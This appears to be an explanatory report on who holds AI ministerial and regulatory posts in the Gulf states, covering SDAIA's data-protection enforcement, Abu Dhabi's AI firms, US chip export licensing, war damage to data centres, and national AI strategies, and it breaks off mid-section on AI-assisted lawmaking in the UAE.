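# AI ministers and heads of AI authorities in the Gulf states

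## Who holds the AI posts in the six Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Oman and Kuwait are Arab monarchies around the Gulf that formed the Gulf Cooperation Council in 1981. Each has put a minister or an agency in charge of artificial intelligence (AI). The UAE, a federation of seven emirates, created a ministerial post for AI in 2017, and Saudi Arabia created a dedicated agency in 2019. The other four states have mostly assigned AI to ministries and agencies that already handled telecommunications or government computing.

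A minister with an AI portfolio sits in the cabinet and argues for AI policy there. In the UAE the rank is minister of state, a cabinet member who has a portfolio but usually no full ministry to run. An AI authority is a permanent government agency with its own staff and a legal mandate for data and AI. Its head runs the agency and may also sit in the cabinet. A council or committee brings together officials, most of whom have other jobs, and usually advises or coordinates. If its chairman is powerful enough, a council may have more influence than a ministry.

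Titles are therefore a poor guide to power. It is more useful to ask whether the holder can issue rules that bind other people, controls a budget, or mainly advises the government and represents the country abroad. One person can also hold posts of different kinds, as the UAE's minister has done since June 2026.

### Omar Al Olama and the UAE

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, made Omar Sultan Al Olama, then 27, the first Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in October 2017. Asharq Al-Awsat reported at the time that the appointment came two days after the government announced its national AI strategy. The same reshuffle produced ministers of state for food security and for advanced sciences, so the AI job began as one of several small portfolios for subjects that the government expected to matter later.

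The UAE's AI portfolio grew in July 2020. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet ministers take their oath before Mohammed bin Rashid* gives the new title as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy, and Teleworking Applications, though English versions now usually say "remote work" instead of "teleworking". According to the same list, two jobs close to AI went to other people. Hamad Al-Mansoori became head of digital government and Mohammed Hamad Al-Kuwaiti became head of cyber security.

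Al Olama became director general of the Prime Minister's Office in 2023, and also of the office of Dubai's crown prince, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Omar Sultan Al Olama*. He also chairs the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy and is vice chair of the World Government Summit and deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation. None of these jobs gives him legal power over AI, but the two director generalships involve him closely in the daily business of the prime minister and the crown prince, which probably helps him get decisions more than his ministerial title does.

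Formally, the minister's office could decide rather little on its own. The World Economic Forum credits him with initiatives that include a training programme for coders, a UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain, and a personal data protection law. An office can run a training programme by itself, but a federal law needs the cabinet and the president.

On June 14, 2026, Sheikh Mohammed announced a federal AI authority with Al Olama as its chairman. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, it reports directly to the cabinet and takes over the functions of three bodies: Al Olama's ministerial office, the digital government side of the telecommunications regulator, and the UAE Data Office. Al Olama keeps his cabinet post and now also oversees the work that went to a separate head of digital government in 2020.

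Under its new mandate, the authority proposes laws and national policies, but others decide whether to adopt them. It sets standards itself for data management, AI and digital services, and ensures that federal entities comply. This gives it real power over federal ministries and agencies, but the announcement mentions no comparable power over private companies. The UAE Data Office could later change this, since the 2021 federal data protection legislation put it in charge of supervising how firms handle personal data.

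Each of the seven emirates also has its own government. The authority's task is only to align their digital projects with federal work, so its compliance power does not clearly extend to Abu Dhabi, which has its own Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC) and state-backed AI companies.

The authority will take over the resources and powers of the three older bodies, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's report of the announcement, *محمد بن راشد يعتمد إنشاء الهيئة الاتحادية للذكاء الاصطناعي والبيانات* (2026). It will also run national data platforms and develop the federal government's digital infrastructure, both of which will need funding. Neither account of the launch gives a budget figure.

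Representation is still a large part of Al Olama's job. In July 2026 he attended the United Nations' global dialogue on AI governance on behalf of the UAE's president, as Al Bayan's *نيابةً عن رئيس الدولة.. عمر سلطان العلماء يشارك في الحوار العالمي* (2026) reported. His full ministerial title still included the digital economy and remote work when Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء* (2026) covered his remarks on AI development on October 8.

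### Abdullah Alghamdi and the Saudi authority

King Salman founded the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) by royal order on August 30, 2019. According to Amlak's *Royal Decrees* (2019), SDAIA reports directly to the prime minister, and the deputy prime minister chairs its board. The first board had eight other members. Four were the ministers of commerce and investment, finance, communications, and economy. The other four were security officials: the interior minister, the national security adviser, and the heads of general intelligence and state security. This split suggests that the government treated national data as a security matter as much as an economic one.

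The king was also prime minister then, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was his deputy. The crown prince has since become prime minister and still chairs SDAIA's board. The Saudi newspaper Okaz gave him both titles in its 2026 report on the cabinet's decision to name that year the Year of Artificial Intelligence. The board therefore answers to its own chairman as prime minister, which gives the agency unusual access to the top of the state but little separation from the person who oversees it.

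Three bodies sit under SDAIA. According to *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), a review of Saudi policy by the consultancy DGA Group, the National Data Management Office handles legislation and governance, the National Information Center operates the country's data infrastructure, and the National Center for AI works on research, innovation and deployment. The National Data Management Office and the National Center for AI were new in 2019. The National Information Center was older, and the king's order let it keep its existing powers until the government had finished SDAIA's legal arrangements.

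On the day the king founded SDAIA, he appointed Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi director of that older body, the National Information Center. Alghamdi later became president of the whole authority. He was still president on September 15, 2026, when TradeArabia's *Need balanced approach to AI innovation, governance* (2026) reported on one of his speeches. Unlike Al Olama, he led an organisation that ran state systems before he led the one that writes the rules for them.

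SDAIA can issue binding rules. The cabinet gave it a broad mandate in Resolution No. 292 of December 2019, which Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* summarises as covering regulation, development, oversight and coordination across sectors. Okaz reported that SDAIA's board, under the crown prince, approved general rules on the secondary use of data, meaning use for a purpose other than the one it was first collected for. The rules cover sharing by government and private bodies. Alghamdi runs the agency, but his personal power to make rules is hard to separate from the board's.

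SDAIA can penalise companies over their handling of personal data. Its committees review violations of the Personal Data Protection Law, and *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes the process. A company has five days to answer a notice of an alleged violation. It can see the statement of claim only after its representative has uploaded proof of authority to an electronic platform and the platform's operators have approved it. The committee may request internal records, summon the parties and bring in experts. It can then issue a warning or a fine of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), which it may double for a repeat offence, and it can make the company publish the penalty. The company has 60 days to appeal to a court. The committees confirmed violations in 48 decisions in 2025, according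 to Riyadh Daily's *Personal Data Protection Law Committees to Impose Penalties on Confirmed Violations*. The cases included marketing messages sent without consent and failures to protect data.

CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* finds that SDAIA enforces mainly through the data protection law, and Gowling WLG describes the authority's 2026 framework for managing AI risk as a flexible guide. A firm that trains a model on customer records without a legal basis therefore risks a fine, but a firm that deploys a poorly tested model faces much less risk from SDAIA if it breaks no data, security or sector rule.

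Alghamdi also represents the kingdom, and in Geneva in July 2026 he discussed cooperation on AI ethics with the head of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, according to Arab News' *Saudi, UNESCO officials discuss AI cooperation* (2026). SDAIA organises the Global AI Summit (GAIN) in Riyadh. The fourth edition was scheduled for September 2026 under the crown prince's patronage, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's AI authority announces details of 2026 GAIN summit* (2025).

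### Where Abdullah Alswaha comes in

Saudi Arabia also has a Minister of Communications and Information Technology, Abdullah Alswaha, whose job outsiders sometimes confuse with Alghamdi's. He ran the Saudi branch of the network-equipment company Cisco before entering government. Business Today's *H.E. Eng. Abdullah Alswaha, Minister of Communications and Information Technology, Saudi Arabia* credits him with leading a digital identity scheme as the country's chief digital officer.

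Much of his influence comes from the bodies he chairs, which include the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, the Digital Government Authority and the Saudi Space Agency, according to his official biography at the ministry, MCIT. He also sits on the board of Humain, the state-backed AI company. The commission regulates cloud computing and data centres. According to DGA Group, the Digital Government Authority sets the standards public bodies follow when digitising their services, and handles digital procurement and licensing frameworks. A separate National Cybersecurity Authority sets security controls for everyone's systems.

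Roughly, Alswaha is responsible for infrastructure and the technology industry, and Alghamdi for data and the state's own use of AI. If a private hospital in Riyadh wanted to run a diagnostic model on rented cloud servers, for example, Alswaha's commission would regulate the cloud provider, and the cybersecurity authority's controls would apply to the system. If the hospital misused patient records, it would answer to the committees at SDAIA. A government hospital would also be subject to the Digital Government Authority's standards and the data policies of SDAIA's data office.

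The roles of the communications minister and SDAIA's president overlap. The 2019 order gave the minister a seat on SDAIA's board, and both men deal with AI abroad. About a week after Alghamdi's meeting in Geneva, Alswaha and the commission's governor held talks in South Korea on AI, digital government and technology investment, according to Arab News' *Saudi tech minister discusses AI, investment partnerships in South Korea* (2026). On those two trips, at least, the minister spoke with investors while the authority's president spoke about ethics.

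### Is SDAIA a regulator?

SDAIA easily fits the definition of an AI authority, but it is less clear whether it is also a regulator, because it builds and runs some of the systems a regulator would supervise.

SDAIA's mandate combines the two roles. In its framework of professional standards, *الإطار الوطني للمعايير المهنية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي*, it describes itself as the national reference for the *tanzim*, development and handling of data and AI, and as the body with original competence over operation, research and innovation. *Tanzim* can mean either regulation or organisation. Tomorrow.City's *SDAIA national reference in the field of data and AI* uses "organization" in its English version of the passage, which sounds much milder than the role the law firms describe. The operating role is clearer. SDAIA provides cloud services and is solely responsible for national data, according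 to Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)*.

SDAIA's data protection work alone makes it a regulator, since it sets rules for others and punishes those who break them. Companies have paid attention because the rules are law, the deadlines are short and the fines are large enough to hurt a medium-sized firm.

Many people also expect a regulator to be independent of what it regulates, and SDAIA does worse on this measure. Clyde & Co calls the committees independent, with fixed terms and members from both law and technology, and appeals go outside the authority. These arrangements protect companies but do less to keep the authority's own systems in check. SDAIA issued the committees' rules of procedure, and the data office that polices data management across the public sector is a sister body of the centre that runs the national infrastructure. Chambers' *Data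 Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) notes that the government would consider moving supervision of the data protection law to that same office, which would leave the structure unchanged.

SDAIA regulates other organisations' use of personal data but largely supervises itself when it operates government AI. The cybersecurity authority can check the security of those systems from outside, but outside checks on other questions, such as whether a government model treats people fairly, are much weaker.

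The UAE has now adopted a similar design. Al Olama chairs its new authority, which combines the Data Office, whose job is to regulate, with the digital government staff who run public services.

### Qatar, Bahrain, Oman and Kuwait

The four smaller states have no close equivalent of SDAIA, and their AI work sits in ministries and agencies with wider duties.

The minister responsible for AI in Qatar is Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, whom Business Today profiles as communications minister alongside Alghamdi and Alswaha. In 2021 the cabinet set up an Artificial Intelligence Committee at his ministry. The committee tracks the national AI strategy across ministries and makes recommendations, but it cannot penalise anyone. The ministry has the budget and the digital government programmes, while the National Cyber Security Agency enforces Qatar's personal data law.

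Bahrain divides the work between a ministry that sets policy and an authority that runs systems. In 2025, Shaikh Abdullah bin Ahmed Al Khalifa headed the Ministry of Transportation and Telecommunications, which sets telecommunications policy. Mohammed Ali Al Qaed was chief executive of the Information and eGovernment Authority, which runs the government's shared computer systems and online services. The authority took its present form in 2015, before any Gulf state had an AI portfolio. Its rules apply mainly to other government bodies.

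In Oman, AI falls under Said bin Hamood Al Maawali, the minister of transport, communications and information technology. Sultan Haitham created the ministry in August 2020 and appointed Al Maawali to lead it; he was still minister in 2025. The ministry administers the 2022 personal data law and has issued the regulations under it, so it can bind private companies on that subject. It has no separate AI authority beneath it on the Saudi model. *OMAN ADVANCES AI AMBITIONS* (Kothaneth, 2026) describes a country moving from AI pilot projects to a structured national programme, which will test the capacity of a ministry that also oversees ports and roads.

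Two agencies in Kuwait could claim responsibility for AI, though it is not the main business of either. The Communication and Information Technology Regulatory Authority (CITRA), which parliament created in 2014, licenses telecommunications companies and has issued binding data privacy rules for service providers. The Central Agency for Information Technology dates from 2006 and coordinates the government's own technology. Omar Al-Omar, a minister of state, had political responsibility for communications in 2025.

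The table lists the posts and their holders. Where a year follows a name, it is the latest year in which that person is known to have held the post.

| State | Post or body | Holder | Created | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Minister of State for AI, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications | Omar Sultan Al Olama | 2017; wider title 2020 | Seat in the cabinet; proposes policy and represents the country |
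| UAE | Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority | Omar Sultan Al Olama, chairman | 2026 | Sets standards for federal entities; proposes laws; runs data platforms |
| Saudi Arabia | SDAIA | Abdullah Alghamdi, president; Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the board | 2019 | Issues data rules; its committees fine violators; runs national data systems |
| Saudi Arabia | Minister of Communications and Information Technology | Abdullah Alswaha | Ministry predates SDAIA | Chairs the cloud and telecommunications regulator and the Digital Government Authority |
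| Qatar | Minister of Communications and Information Technology; AI Committee | Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, minister | Committee 2021 | Ministry runs digital programmes; committee advises and coordinates |
| Bahrain | Minister of Transportation and Telecommunications | Shaikh Abdullah bin Ahmed Al Khalifa (2025) | Ministry predates its AI role | Sets telecommunications policy |
| Bahrain | Information and eGovernment Authority | Mohammed Ali Al Qaed, chief executive (2025) | 2015 | Runs shared government systems; sets rules for public bodies |
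| Oman | Minister of Transport, Communications and Information Technology | Said bin Hamood Al Maawali (2025) | 2020 | Issues binding rules on personal data; runs the national AI programme |
| Kuwait | CITRA; Central Agency for Information Technology | Omar Al-Omar, minister of state for communications (2025) | 2014; 2006 | CITRA licenses and regulates providers; the Central Agency coordinates government technology |

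## Who controls the money, chips and research

Building large-scale AI takes capital, advanced chips and researchers, and the officials responsible for AI policy in the Gulf control little of any of them. In the UAE, the money and the research belong mainly to Abu Dhabi's government and to companies that the president's brother chairs. In Saudi Arabia, most of the money comes from the sovereign wealth fund, which the crown prince controls. Both countries buy their best chips from American firms, so the US government has a say in how much they can build.

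### Sheikh Tahnoon and Abu Dhabi's companies

Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, president of the UAE and ruler of Abu Dhabi, created the AI council AIATC in January 2024. The council develops and carries out the emirate's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment. Its mandate covers only one of the seven emirates, but Abu Dhabi has most of the country's oil and its largest sovereign funds, so the council's investment decisions probably matter more than most federal AI policy.

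Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother, chairs AIATC. The founding board also included Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the sovereign investor Mubadala; Peng Xiao, chief executive of the AI company G42; and Faisal Al Banai, who leads the emirate's research council. The people who set Abu Dhabi's AI investment policy therefore also run the organisations that carry it out.

Tahnoon has been the UAE's national security adviser since 2016. In 2023 he became a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds. He also chairs the country's biggest bank, First Abu Dhabi Bank. As security adviser he can raise chip supplies with the White House as a matter between allies, and as a chairman he can offer investment in return, neither of which Al Olama can do on his own authority.

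G42, founded in 2018, is the UAE's main AI company and includes the cloud business Core42 and the data-centre operator Khazna. Tahnoon controls G42, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Mubadala, Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake have also bought stakes. G42's chairman is one of the most senior officials in the state and much of its business serves state plans, although it is not a government department.

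Mubadala and G42 founded the investment company MGX in March 2024, with Tahnoon as chairman. MGX has invested in the American developers OpenAI and xAI, and joined BlackRock and Microsoft in a partnership to finance data centres and power supplies. Al Olama's new authority can tell federal ministries how to manage their data, but the companies that Tahnoon chairs can finance data centres and buy stakes in the developers whose models run in them.

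### Abu Dhabi's research institutions

The Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), which Abu Dhabi set up in 2020, decides the emirate's research priorities and funds the work. Al Banai is its secretary general and advises the president on strategic research. He previously founded the phone retailer Axiom Telecom and the cybersecurity company DarkMatter.

ATRC's main laboratory is the Technology Innovation Institute, which the cryptographer Najwa Aaraj was leading in 2025. The institute works on AI, cryptography, robotics and quantum computing, but outsiders know it mostly for Falcon, a family of language models that anyone can download. Falcon 40B led a public ranking of open models in mid-2023, and a version with 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) followed that September. Many later Falcon models are much smaller and run on cheaper hardware.

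The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) mainly trains people and publishes research. Abu Dhabi announced it in 2019 as a graduate university. Its president is Eric Xing, a computer scientist from Carnegie Mellon University, and Al Mubarak has chaired its trustees. The university also builds models with G42, including the Arabic model Jais in 2023 and the reasoning model K2 Think in 2025. K2 Think is built on Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Abu Dhabi's researchers can still build on Chinese software, even though G42 has had to give up Chinese hardware to get American chips.

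### The Public Investment Fund and Humain

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and Yasir Al-Rumayyan runs it as governor. In May 2025 the crown prince launched Humain, a PIF company, and became its chairman. Humain builds data centres, sells cloud services and develops AI models. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously built a mobile network for Rakuten in Japan and ran the digital arm of Aramco, the state oil company.

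Humain has taken over some work that began inside SDAIA, whose researchers first developed the Arabic language model Allam. Humain now builds products on Allam, including the chatbot Humain Chat. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and xAI among Humain's partners and describes preparations for a possible public share sale, which has no date or size yet.

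Other state bodies have since invested. Aramco paid $2.6 billion for 49% of Humain, according to a November 1 report (Arab News, *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, 2026). That price values the whole company at about $5.3 billion. The Saudi state owns most of Aramco, so the sale spreads the cost between two state-controlled groups and leaves the state in control. A week later Humain signed financing deals worth $667 million with Infra, the national infrastructure fund (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026).

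Alswaha, the communications minister, presents these plans to foreign companies. In Silicon Valley on September 11, 2026, he offered AI firms computing capacity, capital and market access. The kingdom plans more than 14 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026). A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

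The projects under way are far smaller than 14 gigawatts. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for about 27,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and up to 84 megawatts of capacity. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Fourteen gigawatts is about 170 times the planned 84 megawatts and would need roughly 4.5 million GPUs at the same ratio of chips to power. By the end of August 2026, Humain was already serving customers from AMD systems in Saudi Arabia, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

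The crown prince chairs both Humain and the fund behind it, so he has more say over these plans than Alswaha. At LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh, companies announced more than $15 billion in launches and investments. On August 31, Alswaha credited the crown prince's support, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Leads AI Era* (2026). This was partly courtly politeness, but it also reflects the crown prince's role in decisions on large investments.

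### Sovereign funds in the smaller states

Qatar is the largest AI investor among the other four states. In December 2025 its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, launched an AI company called Qai, which agreed a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the Canadian investment firm Brookfield. The fund has also invested in Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. The Kuwait Investment Authority joined the infrastructure partnership of BlackRock, Microsoft and MGX in 2025, and Oman's sovereign fund bought a small stake in xAI.

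Bahrain has much less to invest. Its importance came from hosting Amazon's first cloud region in the Gulf, which opened in 2019.

### Why the chips need American approval

The US government requires companies to get a licence before selling the most advanced AI chips to certain countries. It introduced these export controls in October 2022 to slow China's progress, and a year later extended them to much of the Middle East, including all six Gulf states. Officials in Washington feared that Gulf buyers might pass chips on to China, and that Chinese companies might rent computing time in Gulf data centres, which is harder to control because no chip crosses a border.

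G42 attracted particular suspicion because it had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and its investment arm had held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China, Mike Gallagher, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. The company denied improper links with China. It had already begun to remove Chinese hardware, and it sold its Chinese investments.

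Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies signed a binding assurance agreement negotiated with the US and UAE governments. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and to accept limits on sharing Microsoft's technology with others. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, took part in the talks and travelled to the UAE twice. The deal made Microsoft partly responsible for policing G42, which also became a large customer.

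The Trump administration preferred agreements with individual governments. On May 13, 2025, during President Trump's tour of the Gulf, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the previous administration's plan to limit chip exports country by country. The same day, Humain announced a first order of 18,000 Nvidia chips. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, Trump and Sheikh Mohamed unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. The campus centres on Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with American companies (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*).

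Even after these announcements, each shipment of chips still needed a licence. Microsoft received new licences for its UAE data centres in September 2025. G42 and Humain had to wait until November 19, when the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for each of them. Earlier that day Humain had announced a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the approval covered less than 6% of its planned purchase.

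| Date | Recipient | What the US government allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | The equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips |
| September 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | The equivalent of another 60,400 A100 chips, delivered as newer models |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips |
| November 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies | Advanced chips in the UAE without individual licences |

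The A100 dates from 2020 and is much weaker than the GB300, so the Microsoft figures represent far fewer modern chips than they seem to.

### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, the US Commerce Department eased the UAE's access to advanced chips. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies, G42 and Core42 receive them without a licence. The same applies to eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. MGX still needs licences, but the department intends to review its applications favourably.

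Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs warned against reports that the rule had lifted the licence requirement for chips across the whole country, since Washington must approve each recipient by name. The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors. New applicants write to the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and Emirati officials have no vote.

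The approval for G42 and Core42 also expires on April 6, 2027, unless the department gives notice otherwise. If the two have not become American companies by then, they must apply again. The Jerusalem Post reports that UAE officials have indicated G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners. Tahnoon may therefore have to give up majority ownership of the country's main AI company to keep its easy access to chips.

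The UAE also committed to matching its AI infrastructure investments with investments in the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment. The rule covers only the UAE, so Humain remains dependent on licences for American chips.

### The argument over security

Critics have objected to the rule on three grounds. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help in the war with Iran did not prove it could keep a data centre secure. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reported that others fear G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing. Some Democrats in Congress suspect a conflict of interest. MGX had used a digital currency from a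 company linked to the Trump family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

The White House denies any conflict of interest. The Commerce Department points to the UAE's system of trade controls and to an American export control officer it keeps there. Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the change would strengthen AI security, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). G42 runs its American chips under a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment, which follows Commerce Department guidelines, according to a company statement carried by AI Spectrum India.

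These replies address fears about smuggling better than fears about renting. An on-site officer can check whether a chip is still in its rack, but finding out who uses it remotely requires records of customers and their work, most of which G42 and its partners hold. Sobolik's point is also still valid, because the department justified the upgrade in its announcement first by the military partnership and the war, which have little to do with how well a company guards its servers.

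### Who negotiated

Tahnoon led the UAE's effort to get chips. He and other officials lobbied for years, and after the war began they went directly to the White House. They pointed to India, which had gained better trade terms after the US named it a major defence partner in 2016, according to The Jerusalem Post. The two countries' presidents, Sheikh Mohamed and Trump, presented the 2025 campus together.

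Saudi Arabia's crown prince dealt with Trump in person, in Riyadh in May 2025 and in Washington that November. During the Washington visit, the foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed the two countries' strategic AI partnership with the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. Alghamdi's authority writes the kingdom's data rules, but the foreign ministry handled the country's most important agreement on AI supplies.

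In November 2026, events in the US again made the chip supply look less certain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had personal relationships with Gulf leaders, was leaving the company. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute said the existing deals were safe because they rest on agreements between governments, though Huang's departure would slow them somewhat. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but to check more carefully how customers use its chips. Members of Congress were also trying to add chip-control bills to the annual defence act.

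### War damage to the data centres

War has damaged data centres in the Gulf. The US and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran retaliated against targets across the Gulf. On March 1, objects hit an Amazon data centre in the UAE and started a fire, and customers in the UAE and Bahrain reported outages, according to the technology news site 404 Media. Amazon soon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

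Six months later, on September 15, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones (separate groups of data centres). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Customers who had stored data only at the damaged sites lost data permanently, while those with copies elsewhere could recover, as Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

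Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce, gave a starker account the same day. Speaking with Al Olama at the company's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco, he said Salesforce had lost both of its UAE data centres on the first day of the war, according to Stan (2026), in *UAE minister*. Salesforce ran the two sites through Amazon for backup and recovery, so he was probably describing part of the same damage. His timing is slightly off, since the first reported outages came on the second day. Salesforce recovered what it could and opened a backup site outside the country.

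Al Olama replied that data centres had become "more important than bridges" and were now targets. He announced that the UAE would change its requirements for them and stop promoting their locations. The government was also considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. In *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, Nvidia executive Ruth Berry told Combs (2026) that the company's plans for the region had not changed.

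New building requirements would be a rare case of the AI minister shaping infrastructure that Tahnoon's companies own. But the minister would probably need Abu Dhabi's agreement to apply them to the largest project, the campus G42 is building there.

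## AI strategies, ethics principles and laws

Official statements in the Gulf often use "governance" to refer to AI strategies, ethics principles and laws alike. A strategy sets goals for the government, such as training specialists or attracting investment. Ethics principles describe how people should build and use AI, but they are non-binding and carry no penalties of their own. A general AI law would set enforceable rules for AI systems across the economy, but none of the six states appears to have passed one. Other laws, most importantly those on personal data, apply to AI without being specifically about it.

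The differences between strategies, ethics principles and laws matter most to people harmed by an AI system. Suppose a government department uses AI to screen housing benefit applications, and the system wrongly refuses a woman because it has confused her income with someone else's. She needs to find out what went wrong, correct the record and have an official review her case. A strategy gives her no way to do this. Ethics principles may recommend that the department help her, but only a law can require it to.

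| State | Strategy | Ethics principles and guidelines | General AI law | Data rules that can reach AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | National AI Strategy 2031 (2019) | Ethics guidelines (2022); AI Charter (2024) | None | 2021 data protection law; exempts government bodies |
| Saudi Arabia | National Strategy for Data and AI (2020) | Seven principles (2022); generative AI guidelines (2024); risk framework (2026) | None | Personal Data Protection Law; fines up to 5 million riyals |
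| Qatar | National AI Strategy (2019) | National AI Policy Brief (2025) | None | 2016 personal data law |
| Bahrain | National AI policy (2025) | General policy for government use (2025); Gulf Cooperation Council ethics manual | Bill under debate | 2018 personal data law |
| Oman | National programme for AI (2024) | Policy on safe and ethical use (2025) | None | 2022 personal data law; exempts many public duties |
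| Kuwait | Draft strategy for 2025–2028 | Part of the draft strategy | None | CITRA's privacy rules for service providers |

### The UAE's strategy and charter

The UAE adopted its National AI Strategy 2031 in early 2019 to become one of the leading nations in AI by 2031, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*. The strategy has eight objectives, including attracting talent, using AI in public services and ensuring good governance. Citizens cannot sue a ministry for missing a target, though the ministry may have to explain the delay to the cabinet.

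In December 2022, Al Olama's office published national ethics guidelines asking developers to make their systems fair, transparent, accountable and explainable. Developers are largely left to check their own compliance. The 2024 AI Charter has twelve principles, including safety, privacy, human oversight and the avoidance of algorithmic bias. One principle is a commitment to obey treaties and existing laws, which was already required.

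The woman in the example could quote the charter's principle of human oversight in a letter to the department, but she could not enforce it. The 2021 data protection law lets people object to automated decisions that seriously affect them and ask for a human review, but it exempts government bodies that process personal data. She would have a stronger claim if a private employer's software had rejected her job application.

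She could still challenge the refusal in court as an administrative decision, but it would be difficult to prove that it was unlawful because she may not know how the system reached it. A new civil transactions law, issued at the start of 2026, might help with claims for compensation. UAE legislation has few provisions on who pays for an algorithm's mistake, and Al Bayan reported in June 2026 that the new law gives judges more room to choose a fair solution where legislation does not cover an issue.

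Nidal Al Tunaiji raised the same problem in an October 2026 column for Al Bayan, asking who reviews an algorithm's decision and who is responsible if it is wrong. Al Tunaiji called for flexible legislation that divides responsibility between the people who develop, operate and use a system. Al Olama's new authority is now responsible for drafting such legislation, according to *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (Ata, 2026). The authority also coordinates the government's adoption of "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, so it will promote the technology while drafting the limits on it.

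The United Arab Emirates has binding AI rules in one small area, the Dubai International Financial Centre, which is a business zone with its own civil laws and courts. In 2023, the centre added a regulation on autonomous systems to its data protection rules. Companies there must tell people when such a system processes their personal data. The regulation does not cover a federal ministry's decisions about benefits.

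### How AI helps write UAE laws

The UAE also uses AI to write laws. In April 2025 the cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office inside its general secretariat, and the government hoped that AI would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Maryam Al-Hammadi, a minister of state and the cabinet's secretary-general, described the project at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The 2025 plan and her account, which appears in Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026), together suggest a process like this:

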